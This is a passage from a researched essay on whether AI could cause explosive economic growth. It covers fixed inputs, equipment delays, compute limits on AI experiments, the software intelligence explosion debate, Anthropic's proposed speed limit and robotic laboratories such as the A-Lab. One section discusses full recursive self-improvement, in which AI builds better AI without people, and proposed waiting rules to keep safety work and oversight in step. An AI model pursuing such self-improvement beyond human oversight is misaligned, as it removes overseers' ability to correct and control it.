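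### Could something that nobody can add stop the loop?

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year. One objection they examine is that output may depend on inputs that don't accumulate. They judge this unlikely (a 10% to 33% probability) to prevent explosive growth.

They first use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Since the beginnings of agriculture, growth has sped up about thirtyfold and one new bottleneck has appeared, the limit on how fast the population can grow. A rule of thumb for rare events then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. But they lower this figure after looking at particular candidates. Buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly a hundredfold expansion, and energy leaves more.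 Even if the economy never used land more efficiently, it could grow at 30% a year for 16 years before running out of land. As for machines and buildings, China's economy has expanded by 15% in a single year, and the world would only need to double that rate, with AI to help.

The historical part of the argument rests on a single bottleneck, so the 40% could easily have been 20% or 60%. The inputs the argument covers are also those that matter for producing goods. Such a list would probably leave out some of the fixed inputs to research, such as the time a cell takes to divide or an illness takes to run its course. These inputs cost little compared with land or energy, and it is unclear how much output growth depends on them. An economy could expand its factories at 30% a year while its medical knowledge grew far more slowly.

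Bloom's estimate of r has a related problem. It comes from a period when researchers were scarce, and it measures how productivity responded when both researchers and their equipment increased. It doesn't measure what happens when only some inputs grow. Erdil and Besiroglu show in an appendix that if an economy needs its inputs in strictly fixed proportions, the input with the worst returns to investment determines how fast the economy can grow. They avoid this result by making the usual assumption that knowledge multiplies all the other inputs, but that is an assumption about production. Within research, an experiment that is hard to add could limit progress in exactly this way.

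The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises the argument on different grounds. It predicts that r will fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, because each additional AI researcher contributes less. It also objects that growth in such models depends on exact parameter values. Accumulating inputs alone gives steady growth if returns to scale are exactly 1, but growth fades if they are slightly lower and accelerates towards infinity if they are slightly higher.

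The second objection applies to models without research. In a model with research, a positive r means that d only has to exceed 1−r. If r fell to 0.1, though, d would have to exceed 0.9, which leaves little room for a fixed input. The first objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, but an r of 0.32 already takes this into account. That r will keep falling is a separate claim, and the critique's main support for it is an analogy with countries that have so many migrant workers that each extra one adds little.

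Another argument in the critique is that people have to want what the economy makes. A pizzeria might get more efficient the more it sells, but at some point its customers would rather have hamburgers. This is a good reason to doubt that measured output will grow by 30% a year, but it is less of a problem for research. A laboratory needs particular things, such as microscopes and chips, and these can become plentiful even if people spend their growing incomes on something else.

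### Waiting for equipment

An accumulable input may take years to build, and the delay slows the whole loop down. Erdil and Besiroglu include this in a model in which output is proportional to the stock of equipment. People set aside a fixed share of output for new equipment, and actual building catches up with that amount gradually. If g is the growth rate without any delay and 1/η is the typical delay in years, the economy grows at

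(η/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4g/η))

The formula can be rearranged so that g equals the actual growth rate times (1 + the actual growth rate × the delay). For example, with a delay of ten years and a g of 30% a year, actual growth is about 13% a year, since 0.13 × (1 + 0.13 × 10) is about 0.30.

| Typical delay | Growth if g = 5% | Growth if g = 30% | Growth if g = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 24% | 62% |
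| 3 years | 4.4% | 19% | 43% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 13% | 27% |
| 30 years | 2.7% | 8.5% | 17% |
| 100 years | 1.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |

Delays hurt a fast-growing economy much more than a slow-growing one. A ten-year delay cuts growth by about a quarter in an economy that would have grown at 5% a year, and by more than half in one that would have grown at 30%. Still, the table shows no ceiling on growth. When the delay is long, growth rises with the square root of g, so quadrupling g doubles growth.

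Erdil and Besiroglu think that the delay is probably a few years and that its effect is small compared with the other uncertainties in their model. They may be right about equipment in general. But their formula overstates growth for long projects, because it assumes that some of the new equipment comes into use almost at once, whereas a particle collider can't be used until it is finished. If every piece of equipment took exactly ten years, growth at a g of 30% would be 10.5% instead of 13%, and with a hundred-year delay it would be 2.5% instead of 5%. Growth still has no ceiling under this kind of delay, but it rises only with the logarithm of g.

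The effect of a delay on research depends largely on where the money comes from. In the formula, the delayed equipment produces the output that pays for more equipment. Telescopes don't do this, since the economy that pays for them grows mostly for other reasons. If that economy grows at 30% a year and telescopes are subject to the same gradual ten-year delay, astronomers have a quarter of the telescopes they would have had without the delay. The number of telescopes still grows at 30% a year, so the delay causes a one-off loss, as a low ρ does.

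### A third input in fixed supply

If some input can never grow, the result depends on ρ again. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, which they call land, to capital and labour, and suppose that AI lets capital do the work of labour. If ρ is below 0, so that land is a complement to the other two, land eventually stops growth, and landowners' share of income rises to nearly all of it. If ρ is 0, growth never stops. With land's share at 5%, output then grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so improvements of 1% a year lead to growth of 20% a year. The same improvements lead to growth of about 1.5% a year while people still do the work and capital's share is a third.

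Trammell and Korinek focus on the case where ρ is 0. They note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that their share is not appreciably rising. This seems to be good evidence that no fixed input is about to hold back the economy, but a small share today does not rule out a ceiling on output. With a 5% share and ρ at −1, output can never exceed 20 times today's level, however much capital accumulates. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 3.2 million times today's level.

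The loop between output and research would slow down before that. With r at 0.32, it stops building up once the fixed input's share of income exceeds 32% (d below 0.68). If ρ is −1, the share rises in proportion to output, so a share that starts at 5% passes 32% after output has grown a little more than sixfold. If ρ is −0.2, output can grow about 11,000-fold first. So a fixed input's share can stay at 5% for a long time, and then a few years of very fast growth could make that input the main constraint.

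The economy has already grown many times over without an increase in the share of resources, which suggests that resources are not a strong complement. Trammell and Korinek offer another explanation for why the share has not risen. Estimates of how well other inputs can replace energy are low over short periods and higher over long ones, which suggests to them that the share has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more sparingly. If so, growth in the very long run depends on research into saving the scarce resource, and it would eventually slow down if r is below 1. They still expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

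The fixed input in research may be the order in which steps have to happen. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which adding researchers speeds up technological progress only up to a limit, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The limit is on technology's growth rate, so technology still improves exponentially, but by no more than a certain percentage a year. AI would get the economy to that rate sooner. The limit might rise as technology advances, for instance if better instruments shortened each experiment, but Trammell and Korinek say one can only speculate about this today.

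### Work that improves slowly

Some inputs improve slowly, which puts them between inputs that accumulate quickly and inputs that never change. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that human work is one of these. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, whereas the task model of research discussed above is by Benjamin Jones of Northwestern.) They treat the economy as a chain of tasks whose weakest links limit total output. Machines improve quickly at their tasks, people improve slowly at theirs, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3.

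When tasks complement each other this strongly, even perfect machines can raise output only by a limited amount if people still do some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of US output, the economy would grow by only 18% in total. If infinitely good machines did 95% of all tasks, output would be 3.6 times as high, and from then on it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

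Their model has a loop like the one described above. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, as in the lab equipment model, and better technology leads to more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines improve as fast as they have in American private business since 1950, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at their own tasks. Growth then reaches only 2.5% in 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those of the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and gets close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks. According to a summary of a February talk on the paper from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), explosive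 growth is possible but would come 75 years late.

A small change in one assumption could turn the slow version into a fast one. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with Φ, which plays the role of r + d. Growth settles down if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. By their approximate formula, Φ for private business crosses 1 when the elasticity between tasks rises from 0.3 to 0.32, and it is 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5. No one knows this elasticity to two decimal places. The speed of the transition is less sensitive, as the acceleration takes decades even when Φ is 2.

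The measurements behind the calculation are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each one was automated. If ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the minimum amount by which machines must have outpaced people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier version of the paper, whose model had AI raising output by only 4% by 2040. Coey objects that nothing in that version is specific to AI and suggests several changes. In the paper, a new idea improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies would have every reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Ideas about AI also count the same as other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves the rest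 of the economy. Coey would add a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, and expects AI to change φ and λ because it helps scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

Changing φ alone could make a large difference. Jones and Tonetti set it at −2, and raising it to −1, with their other values unchanged, would increase Φ for private business from 0.95 to about 1.4. The digital workers would help most where the slow tasks consist of thinking, and wouldn't help much with the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night. Targeted research might help with those tasks if it led to better robots. Coey doesn't calculate how much faster growth would be, and he admits that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a new one.

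Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes the disagreement to how general-purpose AI will be. Charles Jones takes the set of tasks as given and extends a century-long trend in which about 2% of the tasks still done by people move to machines each year. That trend need not hold for a technology that could learn nearly any task. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) replies, in effect, that fast growth has to wait until the vast majority of the weak links are gone, since a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

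An AI that can write a research paper can probably choose the matrix too. The harder weak links in research are in the laboratory. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't represent these separately, because it assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. In the model, the difficulty of automating a kindergarten slows down physics as much as childcare. Real fields differ in the tasks they need, so a field that needs mostly computers could speed up long before the economy does, while one that needs a lot of manual work could lag behind it.

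## Computing power for AI experiments

AI research comes as close as any experimental field to running on computers alone. To test an idea, researchers train a model with it and measure its performance, so their experimental input is mostly computing power. AI also does a growing share of the thinking, so each improvement in AI could speed up the next. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would stop this, partly because they measure the experimental input in different ways.

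### What the chips are for

Before the final training run, which produces the model they release, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test which ideas work, and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Epoch AI, the research group that published the article, estimates that most of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs. GPT-5's final run used less computing than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

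An AI agent that writes the code for an experiment runs on the same kind of chips as the experiment, so a laboratory has to divide its chips between the two. As algorithms improve, the agent needs fewer chips to do the same work, and the laboratory can move the rest to experiments. This works like the fixed budget in the ceiling calculations, with chips in place of dollars. A laboratory that now splits its chips evenly can at most double its experiments this way.

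### Fixed over weeks, growing over years

Over a few weeks, a laboratory is limited to the chips it has, though it can shift some from serving customers to research. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also says that the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 is about triple the 2025 figure, which implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion. If OpenAI had stopped serving users altogether, its research computing would not quite have doubled. Like the old boats that Marshall's fishermen bring back into use, the diverted chips help for a while but add much less than new chips would.

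The supply of computing power grows quickly over years. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You also estimates how much computing power chip makers sell worldwide each quarter in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and Emberson estimates the total available worldwide in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

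| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on all computing | 4-fold | since 2023 |
| OpenAI's spending on all computing | 3-fold | recent years |
| OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development | 1.8-fold | 2024 to 2025 (projected) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, worldwide | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Total computing power of AI chips, worldwide | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |

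OpenAI's research spending is the closest of these measures to the experimental input. It grew more slowly than the company's total spending because serving users took a growing share. The company's research computing grew more than 1.8-fold if a dollar bought more computing in 2025 than in 2024. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the world's total computing power will slow to that rate. A laboratory's computing power can then grow faster only if its share of the world's chips rises.

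Computing power requires chips, data centres and electricity together, so a shortage of any one limits the supply. Chip plants take years to build, and a utility may need years to add the power stations and lines for a data centre. Chips that arrive before the building, cooling and power connection are ready can't be used for research. Individual laboratories can get more computing power by renting it. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. But renting moves computing power from one company to another without adding to the total.

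Money also limits the supply of computing power. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from its present rate of about $40 billion a year, it would reach $640 billion by late 2028, around 2% of US GDP. Investors would pay for that only if they expected very large profits, so growth at this rate probably can't last many more years.

While computing power for experiments keeps growing quickly, a low ceiling matters less in AI than in other fields. With unlimited thinking and 10% more experiments a year, a field with ρ at −1 stays 29 years behind one with ρ at −0.2. If both fields expanded their experiments 2.5-fold a year, the gap would be only three years. Disagreements about ρ in AI research are therefore largely about whether a given advance comes within months or takes a few years.

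### The argument that software progress would stall

In 1966 the mathematician Irving J. Good wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*). In the fastest version of this idea, a *software intelligence explosion*, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on existing chips. This could happen within months because it wouldn't have to wait for new factories or power stations.

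Sceptics answer that researchers can't work out from first principles which training method is best, so they have to run experiments, and experiments take computing power. Extra AI researchers could use the available chips more carefully, but once they had eliminated the waste, further researchers would add hardly anything. Progress would then slow, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more experiments.

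Epoch AI quantified this argument using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. With that value, if thinking and computing count equally at the start, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration based on software alone would fade before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

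In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson doubts that an estimate of ρ from manufacturing applies to AI research. Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites Charles Jones's explanation that when workers become plentiful, companies are short of equipment at first but later invent ways of working that suit the new mix. This takes years or decades in the economy, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since researchers would have to test new ways of doing research, and the tests would need computing power.

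The estimates also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, not what happens when workers get smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times, which is also the ceiling at ρ = −0.4. If they are right, better researchers alone would bring progress to the limit that Epoch AI's figure implies, without any increase in their number. But this relies on eight people's guesses about a situation none of them has seen.

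Davidson considers a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible and doubts that it is below thirty. With abundant cognitive labour, researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, improve every layer of the software and find better ideas to test. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options, so estimates based on manufacturing may well put the ceiling too low. Progress also needs only one route that takes little computing, such as better tools around an existing model. In the production function, the scarcest input limits everything else, but researchers with several routes can choose the least limited one.

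These arguments lead Davidson to put ρ between −0.2 and 0. They are judgements, partly informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, in less than a year, software alone improves AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computing would. Epoch AI may not disagree with this estimate.

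More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If this compares research with and without AI on the same amount of computing, it can be compared with the formula. With thinking and computing counting equally, the ceiling at ρ = −1 is 2, so Anthropic would already be close to it. At ρ = −0.4 a doubling takes about five times as much thinking, and at ρ = 0 it takes four times as much. A doubling is therefore weak evidence about which value is right. A tripling on the same chips would rule out −1, unless thinking counts for more than computing.

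### Counting experiments instead of chips

Davidson also replies that the relevant input to research is experiments rather than chips. The number of experiments a laboratory can run depends on its algorithms as well as its hardware. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Research labour and experiments then both grow during a software explosion, whereas the sceptics' argument assumes that the number of experiments stays fixed.

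Whether the number of experiments can grow changes the condition for progress to keep accelerating. Take the equation dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ, where A is the efficiency of algorithms and R is research speed. If the number of experiments and the amount of thinking both rise in proportion to A, so does R, whatever the value of ρ. The equation becomes dA/dt = A^(φ+λ), and growth keeps accelerating if φ + λ is above 1. For φ below 1, this is equivalent to r, the returns to research, being above 1. If the number of experiments stays fixed and ρ is below 0, R levels off at its ceiling, and growth keeps accelerating only if φ is above 1.

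A sceptic can reply that researchers can't learn enough about large models from experiments on small ones. In that case progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's chips. Better algorithms don't increase that number. They let each chip do more, but the largest runs grow by the same factor, so the laboratory can still fit in only a hundred such experiments at a time.

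Davidson gives two answers to this objection. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the computing power. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run far fewer experiments near that size than it used to. If the objection were right, this should have slowed algorithmic progress, but it has not.

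The historical record is strong evidence against the extreme view that near-frontier experiments (those close to the largest runs in size) and researchers work only in fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence against a moderate view. The number of AI researchers rose a great deal over the same ten years, and if thinking can partly replace large experiments, the additional researchers may have made up for the missing experiments. Companies also still pay for what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run, and they would be unlikely to do so if small experiments gave them all the information they needed.

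The truth could also lie between the two ways of counting. Suppose each time algorithms become twice as efficient, a useful experiment must become 1.4 times as demanding. The laboratory then gets 1.4 times as many experiments instead of twice as many, and the condition for endless acceleration is φ + λ/2 > 1. Laboratories could measure how quickly the smallest useful experiment grows by checking how often results from small models hold up in large ones.

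### One set of data, two conclusions

Only a few researchers have tried to measure how well thinking substitutes for computing in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a company buys far more computing per employee after a small change in relative prices, labor and computing are easy to substitute for each other.

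When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between computing and thinking of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. The two would then be good substitutes, and research would have no ceiling. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, defined as research computing divided by the computing for training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs experiments and thinking in fixed proportions, like planes and pilots.

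The same facts can support both results. Suppose that over some years computing becomes ten times cheaper, while wages and the number of staff stay the same. Over the same period, the size of training runs and the amount of research computing both grow a thousandfold.

| How one counts the input | Price of one unit | Units per employee | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing | falls to a tenth | rise 1,000-fold | 3 |
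| Experiments near the size of the largest runs | rises 100-fold | stay the same | 0 |

If we count raw computing, the company appears to have responded strongly to a lower price, but if we count large experiments, it kept buying the same number even at a hundred times the price, as if it could not do without them.

The two results imply different conditions for a software explosion. If raw computing is a good substitute for thinking, φ + λ has to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible on the existing evidence. If large experiments are essential, φ alone has to exceed 1. They find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

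The data are not good enough to show which of the two estimates is right. No company published how much computing it used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio that the news site *The Information* reported for OpenAI in 2024. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent more on experiments than on final training runs that year. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu point out that the second is at particular risk, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changed.

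The second calculation compares companies and years with the same amount of training computing. Because research computing is assumed to always be a third of that, it can't vary in the comparison either, so only the number of employees can. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that companies with equally large training runs didn't hire fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of computing. That is weak evidence about experiments, which the data do not record separately.

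Whitfill and Wu see one point in favour of the second version. Taking account of training computing changes the result completely, which should not happen if raw computing is the right measure. But the figures for research computing were calculated from those for training computing, so some of the change would appear whichever version was right. The raw-computing result also depends on the data and method used. The elasticity falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing in another way. An elasticity of 0.89 puts ρ at about −0.12 and makes computing and thinking weak complements, with a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's speed. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as similar to the others, although the others are above 1, which makes computing and thinking substitutes.

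Past data may be a poor guide to this question, because companies in these years never had abundant research labour and scarce computing. Labour was expensive and computing was getting cheaper. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, which doesn't affect their conclusions as long as it stays constant. AI could change it. If AI learned to predict a large model's behaviour from runs a hundred times smaller than people need, a hundred small experiments could replace each large one. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised experiments, which could vary how much computing researchers get and so avoid relying on old price changes.

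### When better AI adds to the hardware

The dispute so far has taken the chips as given, but better AI could also help design better chips and help fund more of them by making the economy richer. Forethought's article on whether AI progress will accelerate once AI research is automated gives rough odds that each of these feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress by itself. The odds are about 50% for software improvements, 65% for chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, so the slower loops are more likely to keep going.

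Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) have since published the mathematical work behind that article in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model several sectors whose research makes the others' research more productive. They distinguish this technological loop from an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. This result extends the condition r + d > 1 to an economy in which software and chips improve at different rates and help each other improve.

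In an invented example, 1% more effective computing, from any source, leads to 0.7% better algorithms and 0.4% more or better hardware. Neither feedback loop would sustain itself alone, because each produces less than 1% in return. Together they produce 1.1%, so growth accelerates. Software responds within weeks or months, so its feedback soon raises the initial 1% to about 3.3%, where it stops. That 3.3% leads to 1.3% more hardware, which starts another, slightly larger surge once the chips are running. The time it takes to build hardware therefore determines how often surges come. If new chips take two years, the surges become about four times as large in ten years.

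In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth cannot occur, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would become extremely fast before some limit outside the model stopped it. A large chip plant takes not much less than six years to plan and build, so the timing is sensitive to construction delays.

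They also find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if task automation advances fast enough, and the result depends heavily on that condition. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to continue at roughly its historical pace, and their model, which has a similar loop, produces decades of modest growth. The two papers disagree more about how soon AI will be able to supply scarce inputs, in chip plants as well as in software, than about whether those inputs matter.

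### How long a training run takes

More chips allow more experiments per year, but they don't necessarily make one experiment finish sooner. A model learns in steps, and in each step the chips process a batch of examples and adjust the model slightly. The next step starts from the adjusted model. A run of a million steps at eight seconds each takes about three months.

A laboratory can speed up a training run by using more chips, which share the work within each step, whereas Lenski could not make the bacteria in his evolution experiment divide faster by buying more flasks. The speedup is limited because the chips have to exchange their results before the next step can start. Larger batches also let the laboratory take fewer steps, but beyond some size the extra examples in a batch teach the model little. Adding chips therefore shortens a run a good deal at first and then hardly at all.

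Better algorithms shorten runs without more chips. If training a model of a given capability takes a tenth of the computing it used to, a run that lasted 90 days takes about nine. Laboratories have mostly used such gains to train larger models instead of shortening their biggest runs. Small improvements save little time. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu mention, which would save less than a day in a 90-day run.

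Smaller experiments save much more time. If a full run occupies all of a laboratory's chips for 90 days, an experiment a thousandth as large takes nine days on 1% of the chips and less than one day on 10%. A team using 10% of the chips could then run about 400 experiments in a row each year if no time were lost between them, compared with four full-sized runs on all the chips. AI can help most by shortening the time between experiments, because it can read the results and write the code for the next experiment within minutes. The number of successive rounds in a year, like the total number of experiments, therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative enough.

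With computing, testing ideas in turn also need not take longer than testing them side by side. Ten experiments that each need all the chips for one day take ten days whether they run one after another or all at once with a tenth of the chips each. Running them in turn gives a first result after one day, and the team can drop the other nine if that result answers the question. A drug company can't do this, because putting ten times as many cells on a compound doesn't make the cells respond sooner. This works only if the chips can share one experiment efficiently.

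Finished models need tests too. A company can run thousands of short test tasks at once, but testing how an AI agent behaves over a week of work may take a week. Faster chips and models shorten the test somewhat, but they don't shorten the time the agent spends waiting for people or outside systems.

### A delay made by rule

Some delays in AI research may soon be deliberate. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. Amodei argued that safety work needed time to catch up, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei proposed principles for a law on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including speed limits to prevent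 full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without needing people.

The speed limit Amodei seeks would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. The Straits Times sees the gap between this period and the proposed 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

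A wait of fixed length hardly affects slow development but severely limits very fast development. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each had to wait for the previous one and nothing useful happened during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
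| 10 days | 37 | 15 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Almost no time | no limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast research became. But people and older models could keep working during the wait, and the chips could keep running experiments, so the real delay would be shorter than in the table. Each generation might also be a bigger improvement than it is now, since the rule limits how often a company can start from a better model but not how much it can improve one in between.

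If a shortage of computing power for experiments already limits research, a stronger model adds little, and keeping it out for 60 days slows progress only slightly. If thinking can replace most of the computing, the model would speed up research a great deal, and the same wait would slow progress much more. A 60-day waiting rule would therefore slow development most in the case that worries its supporters, a software explosion that a shortage of computing power does not stop.

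Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a company that voluntarily waited 60 to 90 days could lose most of its lead. A law would impose the same delay on every company it covered, but not on developers in other countries unless their governments agreed to one as well.

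## Robotic laboratories

Most AI experiments need only computers, but chemists and biologists also need furnaces, incubators, measuring instruments and somebody to carry samples between them. Laboratory equipment is a clear example of an accumulable input, because a laboratory that wants more furnaces can order them. Robots make the manual work accumulable too. According to *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), they are meant to take over researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks.

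An automated laboratory repeats a cycle of five steps. Software designs a batch of experiments, robots prepare the samples, reactions run or cells grow, instruments measure the results, and software analyses the data and designs the next batch. Better AI speeds up design and analysis, and better robots speed up preparation and measurement, but neither does much to shorten the reactions or cell growth. A laboratory can also automate the physical work without automating the choice of experiments, or the reverse. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a pipetting robot that follows a fixed script and a program that picks experiments for a person to carry out.

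### Seventeen days at the A-Lab

Computers predict new materials much faster than chemists can make them. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California built the A-Lab to narrow that gap. It makes inorganic powders by mixing simpler powders and heating them.

For each target compound, a program trained on 33,343 published procedures suggested up to five recipes, and a second program suggested a temperature. A robot weighed out the powders, and a mixer blended them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes. A robotic arm then loaded the dried samples into one of four furnaces, each with room for eight. The furnace warmed slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the final temperature, and stayed there for four hours. For a recipe at 900 °C, heating takes about seven hours in total, and cooling takes several more. Another arm ground the product and put it in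 an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan, which shows how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. If less than half of the sample was the target compound, an algorithm proposed a new recipe.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported on 17 days of autonomous synthesis. It originally counted 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a tally that *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still repeats.

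The main published criticism came four months later, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets assumed that each kind of atom has its own regular places in the crystal, but in many real materials similar atoms share places at random. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

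The A-Lab team then rechecked the X-ray data by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of 40 successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and explain that "novel" meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports a result of 36 of 57.

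The A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day and made about two of its target compounds a day. Its robots made most of the compounds they set out to make, but a much smaller number were new to science, far fewer than the first version of the paper implied. More robots would not have settled the dispute, which was about how to interpret the scans. Xu and colleagues recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, since a laboratory can run more experiments without producing better evidence.

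Most of the A-Lab's cycle is spent waiting for samples to heat and cool. Mixing and scanning take 17 minutes per sample, while heating alone takes seven hours. All 353 scans would have kept the X-ray machine busy for only two of the 17 days, so the team could have added several furnaces before needing a second X-ray machine.

Szymanski and colleagues call the four-hour hold short and say that longer heating, with regrinding in between, could have given purer products. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 clear failures. The team obtained two more compounds by regrinding some failed samples by hand and heating others to higher temperatures. A laboratory can therefore shorten the heating, but it loses some results.

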